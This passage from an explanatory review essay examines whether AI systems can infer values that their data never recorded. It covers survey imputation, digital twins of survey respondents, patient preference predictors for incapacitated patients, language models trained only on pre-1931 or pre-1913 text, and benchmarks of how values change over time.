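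A shared standard could also reduce the problem with the Borda count. If raters understand "helpful" in the same way and differ only through random mistakes, their disagreements may resemble the kind of noise under which reward models still give the right ranking. Yeh and colleagues' relabeling suggests that a shared standard is hard to achieve. Their three annotators knew the dataset well and were judging the same qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, but they still differed in how strict they were.

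Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think a majority should always decide what a standard means. If most raters fail to notice a form of discrimination, a chatbot trained on their ratings will probably repeat it. Developers could instead choose raters from the group most at risk, or give the most weight to whoever objects most strongly. For the college chatbot, that might mean asking low-income students which information they need. The company would have to know that such students were among its customers, which it could not learn from its ratings alone.

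Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the proposal on a chatbot. They accept that learning from preferences can work well for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or checking math homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort or accuracy against length.

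## Predicting answers people never gave: opinion surveys and incapacitated patients

The surest way for the college company to learn what low-income students need is to ask them. But surveys are expensive and people get tired of answering them, so survey researchers have started using AI to predict the answers people would have given. These predictions offer the most direct test of whether a system can work out something its data never recorded, because researchers can compare them with the same people's actual answers. Doctors would like similar predictions for patients who can no longer speak for themselves, but there may never be a real answer to compare those with.

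### Three kinds of missing answer

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their opinions and habits since 1972. It interviews a new sample of adults each time, and most of its questions have appeared in only one or two years. The survey's designers tend to add a question after an issue has become prominent, so the survey can miss the period when opinion began to change.

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) built a model to fill such gaps, using the answers 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. They reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree. This table uses invented data to show the three kinds of gap.

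| Year | Person | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | Agree | ? | ? |
| 1990 | 2 | ? | ? | ? |
| 2010 | 3 | Disagree | Agree | ? |
| 2010 | 4 | Agree | Disagree | ? |

Person 2 skipped question A. The survey didn't ask question B in 1990, and it has never asked question C.

For each prediction, the model combines three lists of 50 numbers, which stand for the question, the person and the year. The language model Alpaca-7B produces the question's list from its wording, so questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The lists for the person and the year start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the recorded answers, so people who answer alike end up with similar numbers. To predict what person 1 would have said about question B in 1990, the model can use her answer to question A and the answers that people like her gave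 to question B in 2010.

Kim and Lee tested the model by hiding about a tenth of the data at a time. They hid single answers, then all the answers to a question in one year, then all the answers to a question across all years. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of agreeing to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They also added up the predictions to estimate the share of Americans on each side.

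| What was missing | AUC | National shares predicted to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| A question in some years | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| A question never asked | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The model did well at estimating opinion in years when a question was not asked. The question on same-sex marriage that Kim and Lee studied was asked only from 2006 to 2018, but the model estimated support back to 1972. Its estimates closely followed 16 polls that other organizations took between 1992 and 2015. No matching polls cover the first 20 years, so the estimates for that period remain unchecked. A general language model, which lacks these dated survey answers, can misdate changes in a nation's values.

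Kim and Lee made the same comparison for 624 other combinations of question and year that were missing from the General Social Survey. The predictions differed from outside polls by 12 percentage points on average. When the General Social Survey and an outside poll included the same question in the same year, their results differed by 11.2 points, so most of the apparent error may come from differences between surveys.

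Much of the model's accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer a question. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers that represented respondents, so that the model was in effect predicting for the wrong person, the AUC for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720. This was still slightly higher than the AUC for the right person on questions nobody had answered. Other people's answers to a question therefore seem at least as useful for predicting a person's answer as everything the survey recorded about that person.

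A value that no survey designer thought to ask about is most like the never-asked question, but the model would probably predict it less well than the score of 0.701 suggests. Kim and Lee hid questions that the survey had asked, often alongside others on related subjects. They acknowledge that their result doesn't show how well the model would do on a topic the survey has never covered.

The model was also somewhat less accurate for racial minorities, political independents, and people with less education or income. Kim and Lee found a similar pattern with a method that ignores the wording of questions, so they doubt that the language model's training text is the main cause. They suggest that these respondents' opinions are less closely correlated with one another. If so, the model will do worst for people whose opinions are hard to predict from their other opinions, and asking these people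 directly is most informative.

### Models of particular people

Several companies now sell "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. About 1,800 Americans had already answered more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic choices, which took them nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers put each person's answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Before collecting the data, they publicly registered the 164 outcomes they would measure.

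Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that misses by one point scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome. A correlation near 1 means that people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too, and 0 means that the twins' answers didn't help predict which people gave higher answers.

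| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only about 0.12 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. The difference between the full twins and those built from demographics alone could be due to chance. The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them.

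Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's answers, while correlation measures how well predictions track the differences between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

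The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. Where information about a person was missing, the twins seem to have reflected the model's own leanings. They were more trusting than the people they represented, more willing to pay taxes for health care and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They were also worse at telling people apart when one answer to a question sounds more respectable than the others, a serious weakness in a tool for studying values. The twins estimated the average answer to a question about as well as a survey of 10 people.

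Peng and colleagues also tried the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and saw no overall improvement. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, got similar results with later models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. In one test, the twins decided whether to refuse a vaccine, a scenario psychologists use to study the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse, but in the five models whose rates Zhang and Ma describe, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins did.

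### Where the 85% figure comes from

Park and colleagues had reported much more encouraging results. They gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, and the model predicted those people's answers to General Social Survey questions with a "relative accuracy" of 85%.

Relative accuracy divides the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model matches 68% of them, its relative accuracy is $68/80 = 85\%$. This adjustment is reasonable, since we shouldn't expect a model to predict people better than they predict themselves. But the model still got only 68% of the answers right, not 85%. The dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins had earlier produced a relative accuracy of 88%, yet the correlation for its twins was only about 0.2 on the new questions.

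The two teams also calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. In this invented example, a model predicts the same three answers for everyone.

| 1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree | Nora | Omar | Pia | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should teach children to be honest | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
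| The government should do more for the poor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Shops should track customers' phones | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Across questions, the model's answers correlate at 0.98 with Nora's, 1.00 with Omar's and 0.87 with Pia's, and its accuracy by Peng and colleagues' formula is 0.89. But its answers don't distinguish the three people on any question. It has learned only that honesty is more popular than phone tracking. For their twins, Zhang and Ma found medium to large correlations across questions within a person, but most of the correlations across people were below 0.30.

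The interviews may still have captured something that questionnaires miss, since people could explain themselves in their own words. Peng and colleagues point out that the transcripts aren't public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. The model's training text may also have included well-known survey questions and their results. A fairer comparison would ask interview-based twins new questions and measure how well their answers distinguish one person from another.

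### Adding predictions to a real survey

Weak predictions can still help someone who only wants to know the average. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) proposes combining such predictions with real answers to correct the model's errors.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they are in good health, and 55% say yes. A model predicts the answer from age, education, income and similar facts. For these 1,000 people it predicts 60%, so it is 5 points too high. The model then makes predictions for three million people in a census file that records the same facts but not their health, and it predicts 62%. The higher figure suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly less healthy people than average. Subtracting the model's known error gives an estimate of 57%. In symbols,

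$$\text{estimate} = \bar{f}_{\text{census}} + \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{survey}} - \bar{f}_{\text{survey}}\big) = 62 + (55 - 60) = 57,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the model's average prediction for each group and $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the real answers. A model that is always too high does no harm, because the term in parentheses removes its average error.

If the predictions account for a share $R^2$ of the variation in answers, a survey of $n$ people becomes about as precise as one with $n/(1-R^2)$ people. For example, 1,000 interviews become about as precise as 1,111 when $R^2$ is 0.10, and about as precise as 1,042 when $R^2$ is 0.04 (a correlation of 0.2).

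Wei and Zhu tested predictions of people's survey answers on 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and a national health survey. Predictions from ordinary statistical models trained on real survey answers added the equivalent of 7% to 12% more respondents, and those from the best language models added just under 3%. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions. Language models looked most useful for new questions that have no past answers to train on. On self-rated health, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 real answers.

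The method only works for questions that some people have already answered, and it estimates averages, so it can't show what any one person thinks. It is also limited to the survey's list of possible answers. Using it in the Moral Machine would have made the estimates more precise, but respondents would still have been forced to choose between the options given.

### Patients who cannot say what they want

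Averages are of limited use to a doctor with one patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Paramedics revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

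Her case is unusual in its details, but the problem is common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults can't decide for themselves when an important decision comes up. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, most often a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

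Surrogates often guess wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on a review of 16 studies that asked people whether they would want, for example, resuscitation if they were in a coma. Their surrogates separately predicted the answers and were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen themselves did no better than those assigned by law, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. (The evidence on talking is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study from 1994 in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes.)

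As with the digital twins, an accuracy percentage means little without a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on hypothetical strokes. Surrogates correctly predicted whether patients would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across all four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, which was little or no better than chance once the researchers adjusted for how popular each answer was.

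Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no personal information. It assumes that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and that otherwise they don't. The rule is therefore always wrong about someone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. In the scenarios where the researchers could test both, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why both figures are higher than surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%.

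### From demographics to personal data

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment wishes in many situations. When a patient lost the ability to decide, a statistical model would use the answers of similar people to estimate what she would want. As Funer and Hempeler explain, Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use the estimate. It could inform a conversation between doctors and family, serve as a default unless the surrogate objected, or be a stronger default that only compelling reasons could override.

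Many people like the idea of a patient preference predictor. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom would want one to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though they wanted to decide how doctors used the predictor. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

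Critics objected that demographic data is the wrong kind of evidence. If 80% of women like S would refuse artificial feeding, that may be a good reason to bet that S would too, but it isn't a reason S herself would have considered. She might have thought about her faith, her husband or a documentary she once saw.

Earp and colleagues designed their personalized predictor to answer this objection. Developers would further train an existing language model on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, medical records, questionnaires, recorded conversations with doctors and, if she had agreed, social media posts and shopping histories. They could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. The predictor would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have. It might predict that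 S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning, though it was not a language model. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of aging to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, one used information that medical records would probably contain, and one used richer data about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

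The comparison with partners is the most informative part because the model and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The 70.6% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of participants wanted resuscitation. These results also cover only resuscitation, and S's family faces a different decision.

### When the true answer is out of reach

The researchers could check predictions against what the Swiss participants said they wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why such a check may be impossible for a patient like S. She may never have thought about the question, and nobody can ask her now. If doctors stop treatment, she dies. If they continue and she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would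 have said before.

Researchers therefore test predictors and surrogates on healthy people who imagine being ill. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide, and again afterward if they recover. That would be better evidence, but people's wishes can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. A predictor could match what a patient said earlier but be wrong about what she would say now.

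The April 2026 article replies to the many critics of the personalized predictor. It argues that the predictor is feasible, partly on the basis of Park and colleagues' interviews, and that a medical version with an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, while the surrogates' 68% is the percentage of answers they got right. If people repeated their answers 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, a predictor with a relative accuracy of 85% would be right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates. The article is more convincing when it says that only building and testing a predictor can settle how accurate it would be.

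### Authenticity, reasons and autonomy

Several critics doubt that a patient's online life shows what she values, because people post the version of themselves they want others to see. A joke about "pulling the plug" may be weak evidence of how someone would choose in a hospital. Earp and colleagues accept this but answer that people also present themselves favorably when they plan their care with a doctor. For example, a father might stress his religion because his daughter is in the room. They add that the predictor could use interviews and medical records instead, and that patients could forbid the use of their posts.

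This shows that other sources have the same fault, but it doesn't show how a developer would correct for it. Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, had warned of a deeper problem. Even with personal data, a language model might fall back on the most common view in its original training text when the patient held an unusual one. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical matter that depends on how developers train the model. The digital twins suggest that it's hard to solve, because they had 500 answers to work from and still stayed closer to the model's default than to the person.

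A second group of critics thinks that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues are skeptical, because knowing that a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery helps his family even if they never learn why. A language model can also offer reasons for its prediction. It might cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could then judge how much the email should count.

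Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, uses this example to argue against personalized predictors. If such an email exists, the family would do better to read it themselves, with its date and recipient, because training a model on it discards the context that shows whether the man was joking or upset. If nothing like it exists, the prediction must come from patterns in other people's text, so the personalized predictor is really a demographic one that sounds like the patient. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant passages in the patient's own writing and shows them word for word.

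The search tool seems clearly better when there is an email to find, because the patient wrote the email, whereas the reason a language model gives for its prediction may not be what produced it. The other half of the dilemma is too simple, because evidence comes in degrees. A woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written for years about independence, caring for her mother and her faith. No single passage would settle the matter, but together they might make one choice much more likely. Kim and Lee's model still predicted well after they removed the 50 questions most closely related to the target question, so answers to less related questions can still help. But their model could also learn from thousands of people who had answered the target question, and Marchegiani thinks a personalized predictor was supposed to avoid relying on this kind of population pattern.

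The argument about autonomy is that even a perfect prediction of what a patient would choose is not the patient's own decision. Signing an advance directive, a document that states which treatments a person would accept, does more than provide evidence of that person's preferences. Funer and Hempeler compare it to giving consent in person, which is an act of will. They would rather developers used AI to help people write directives than to guess the wishes of people who never wrote one.

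Earp and colleagues also give priority to advance directives, so the two sides disagree mostly about where to focus effort. They answer that most people still don't plan in advance, although health systems have promoted it for decades, and that a recent review found no evidence that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler concede that the record is mixed but think better digital tools could improve it, though on either view someone still has to decide for S.

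In response to an objection, Earp and colleagues clarify that their predictor should aim at the choice that best fits a patient's values, rather than the choice she would actually make. On their view, a man who refused all injections because he was terrified of needles might still want doctors to give him life-saving drugs through a vein once he is unconscious. Most people would probably agree, but it is harder to say whether a dread of depending on others is a fear to set aside or one of the patient's deepest values. A predictor can't make that distinction without a normative assumption. The usual tests don't help, because they compare predictions with the choices people state. If the man had said "no" to injections in a questionnaire, a predictor that correctly identified his values would be marked wrong.

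Earp and colleagues take up a suggestion from two of their commentators, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, that would avoid some of this guesswork. The predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, and she could correct it before signing. She could say, for example, that she minds the dependence rather than the needles. Her signature would make the document her own decision, and her corrections would show developers where the predictions were wrong.

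## Language models trained only on old texts

Nobody can ask the people of 1880 what they valued, just as nobody can ask S what she wants. Kim and Lee could fill in missing survey years because other people had answered the same questions at other times, but regular opinion polls only go back to the 1930s. Earlier generations left behind mostly writing. In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth hope that language models trained on that writing could extend measures of attitudes and beliefs into the past.

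An ordinary language model is badly suited to representing the past, because its training data includes text written since then. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that showing modern models samples of period prose generally didn't make them write like people of the period. Further training on a few hundred examples produced a fairly good imitation, but readers could still tell it from real period prose. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on only old text.

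### Two models with a cutoff date

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie-1930, which they believed was the largest language model trained only on old texts (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court opinions. The cutoff is 1931 because works from before then are now in the public domain in the United States.

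The team also trained a "modern twin" on text from today's web, using the same design and the same amount of computing. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closes about half of the gap, and the two models do about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. Poor scanning probably explains some of the rest. In one experiment, models trained on machine-read pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on pages that people had transcribed.

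Keeping later knowledge out was difficult. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The released version still has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Modern attitudes could also enter a model when developers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then had one of Anthropic's Claude models rate talkie's answers and trained talkie toward higher ratings. They acknowledge that this makes its behavior less true to the period. After this stage, for example, the smaller version wrote in listicles. For anyone studying values, this is a bigger worry than a stray fact about Roosevelt,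 because an AI judge's ratings might reflect modern ideas about what is decent to say.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To limit modern influence in its conversational training, the researchers allowed answers to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". However, a Claude model wrote some of the questions, which people then checked.

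### Whose writing survives

Digitized books from Harvard's libraries make up 97.68% of the 1913 model's training text. For a person's values to reach the model through these books, someone had to write them down, a publisher had to print them, and a university library had to acquire the book and keep it for a century or more. The writers, publishers and librarians were not trying to record what the public cared about.

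The remaining 2.32% includes the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where defendants and witnesses who would never have published a book described their lives aloud. These proceedings make up 0.07% of the text, and debates in Parliament make up about five times as much.

*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) reports word counts for a separate collection of 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. Parliamentary and legal texts made up 37% of the documents, and "he", "him" and "his" appeared five times as often as "she" and "her". Pronouns show who a text is about rather than who wrote it, but the imbalance fits what historians know about Victorian publishing.

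In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about their age, work and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often from London, and many were physicians, journalists or gentlemen. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply gave James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Talkie therefore blends about a century of print, and someone who asks for the values of 1930 may get those of 1860.

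More text of the same kind would still leave out the same people, but some other records include people of lower social standing. Breen suggests building models around parish registers, account books and court testimony, though a clerk usually decided what those records included.

### Testing how well models write as people did

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous authors, whose books a commercial model might have memorized. They also sought out writers a random sample would miss, including women, a formerly enslaved man, and authors published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

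Each question specifies whose answer the model should give. One asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have described, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead and founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. A wrong answer comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model can't find the right one by picking whichever sounds old.

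For models whose internals they could inspect, Underwood and colleagues compared the probability each model assigned to the real answer with the probabilities it assigned to the wrong ones. Talkie scored highest overall. On questions that ask for a passage in a particular writer's voice, it gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, against 13.6% for its twin trained on modern text. Training on old text clearly helped, but talkie did little or no better than guessing, which would succeed roughly 13% to 25% of the time because each question has three to seven wrong answers.

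Models also wrote their own answers. A Claude model scored these by comparing them with real and wrong answers, on a scale where an average real answer gets 90 points. Two smaller models trained for the purpose judged the style.

| Model | Score for writing in a given voice | Years too modern | Resemblance to human writing (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 32.9 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
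| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with further training | 53.8 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

The models that best imitated the past had also been trained on later texts. Talkie scored low partly because it has trouble following complicated instructions, a weakness that reveals little about its grasp of the period. The high scores also depend less on viewpoint than one might expect. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions but the wrong descriptions of the writer, its score fell only from 68.0 to 54.3.

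The recent models' mistakes could mislead anyone who wants to learn about values, because the models tended to exaggerate the differences between old prose and modern norms. Characters said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women became excessively pious. A student who asked such a model what Victorians thought about marriage could get an exaggerated version of Victorian views. However, when shown one of their own failed answers beside a real one, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time.

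### A period's texts and its people

A model could get a perfect score on *Chronologic* and still misrepresent most people alive at the time, because its correct answers come from published writing. Underwood and colleagues say that a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build.

In a hypothetical town in 1880, 100 of the 1,000 adults write for newspapers or publish books. If asked whether a wife should control her own wages, 80 of these writers would say no, as would 360 of the other 900 adults. A model trained on everything the town printed would learn that about 80% of opinion was against it, when the real figure is 44%. If the writers had published ten times as much, the model would have become more confident in the 80% figure.

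Even the 80% figure depends on the assumption that the writers printed what they believed and that each wrote about equally often. People also seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so an undisputed value may leave less text than a disputed one.

Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that these models capture the structure of surviving archives rather than simulate past minds or populations. He ranks claims on a "validity ladder" from textual to discursive to population-level. For example, a textual claim might be that novels of the 1880s often pity wives who work. A discursive claim might be that respectable public debate treated such work as a misfortune. A population-level claim might be that most people disapproved of it, and a researcher needs evidence from outside the model to support that claim.

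Such evidence is scarce. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model of a whole era can be checked only against sources such as period polls, and only on questions those polls included. The oldest poll question it cites, on whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her, dates from 1936, six years after talkie's cutoff.

People may draw conclusions about past populations from these models anyway. Yakura and colleagues had 240 British and American participants talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess how it would judge moral questions. Beforehand, both groups thought that people 100 years ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Those who talked with talkie lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and no longer saw a decline. Those who talked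 with GPT-5.5 barely changed their view. Talking with such a model evidently changes what people today think people in the past believed, but the researchers state that it doesn't establish what those people actually believed.

### Knowing where a country stands and when it changed

For recent decades, researchers can check models against surveys. The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people in dozens of countries over several rounds. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used the survey's results from about 1999 to 2023 to test four general language models on 40 countries. These models' training data has no early cutoff, so a lack of text from the period would not explain any errors.

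The researchers asked each model how a country's adults would answer ten of the survey's questions. They placed the predicted and real answers on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on physical and economic security to a focus on tolerance, equality and self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the map's center.

| Model | Distance from the country's latest position | Years behind the latest survey | Share of real movement captured | Timing better than chance |
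|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% | Barely |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% | No |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% | No |

All four models placed countries fairly close to their positions in the latest survey, but when the question gave no year, their placements tended to be several years out of date. Adding the year of the survey to the question made almost no difference. The share of movement in the table covers the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction.

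Most countries drifted toward secular values and self-expression over these years, so a model could score well on direction by moving every country the same way. Daryani and colleagues therefore compared each step in a model's account with what the country did in the same years, then shuffled the steps and compared again. Shuffling should have made the match worse if a model had the timing right, but for two of the four models it made no significant difference. GPT-5.5 did better than chance among the 14 countries with the most surveys, but only Gemini passed every version of the test.

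The models did even worse on countries that reversed direction. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, clearly did so during the period. With four models, that made 24 reversals to reproduce, and the models produced a sharp turn of reasonable size in four of the 24.

It is hard to date changes in values from text alone, because text about a country usually describes what its people are like without saying when they became so. A method that sorts the text by date first has a better chance. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly American writing in each decade linked more than 20,000 concepts, such as smoking, to moral words like "bad". Its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the associations that people reported between 2011 and 2018. No such reports exist for earlier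 decades, so the researchers had to check those estimates against cases where they knew what to expect, such as countries at war.

### Training on one century after another

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI should learn from history how values change, and they built a set of tests for methods of teaching this. They worried that systems trained on today's preferences would reinforce today's moral blind spots, as a system trained in 1800 might have helped to prolong slavery.

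They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two models on each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of their time. A questionnaire of 5,104 items, covering moral dilemmas and worldviews, turns each model's values into a list of 19 numbers. An AI system then moves through the centuries, learns from the preferences of each century's model, and faces one of three tasks:

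- In PG-Follow, it should match the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, it should come close to the values of later centuries that it hasn't seen yet.
- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also influence the stand-in for the public, and the question is whether that helps or hinders the move toward later values.

Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. One retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The other predicts future preferences from how they have changed so far, then trains the system on that prediction.

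Projection did not clearly help. On PG-Predict, which tests how well a system anticipates later values, projection raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5 when training used a separate reward model. With a newer method that learns directly from comparisons, the best projection scored 31.3, but simple retraining, which does not forecast later values, had the highest score overall at 31.7. On PG-Coevolve, projection scored slightly higher, 39.0 to 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

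The stand-ins are also doubtful. Qiu and colleagues made them by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so even their 18th-century model had been trained on text about the abolition of slavery. The researchers report that the stand-ins showed only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Talkie and the 1913 model avoid most of this problem, but each has a single cutoff, and a new version of *ProgressGym* would need a series of models with successive cutoffs.

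Projection also assumes that values will keep changing the way they have been. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts two possibilities in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* If values wander at random, any trend will eventually fade or reverse. If societies slowly improve, they should tend to approach certain values from any starting point and seldom leave them for long. Telling these possibilities apart would take centuries of data from many cultures. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, which looks at 16 questions from the General Social Survey, raises a more immediate difficulty. Progress can provoke a backlash, and the hard part of forecasting is predicting when it will.

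*ProgressGym* scores a system by how closely it matches later values, whatever they were, to avoid building in its creators' own view of progress. But a system that correctly predicted that values would become crueler would also score well.

### Can a record contain values that nobody has stated yet?

Some critics think that no method of this kind could work, because the values that matter most for the future aren't in the record. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a well-known version of this argument in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She compares AI systems trained on human data to mirrors, which can only reflect what people have already said and done. She argues that people must keep deciding who to become, that a reflection of their past can't do this for them, and that if they rely on it for guidance, they will carry old patterns into the future.

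Applied to talkie, the argument is that the model learned from text written by 1930, when some of what people now care about had no name. For example, English had no common term for sexual harassment until the 1970s, although women had endured it for centuries. On this argument, a model that continues the patterns in its training text will keep describing the behavior as gallantry or bad manners.

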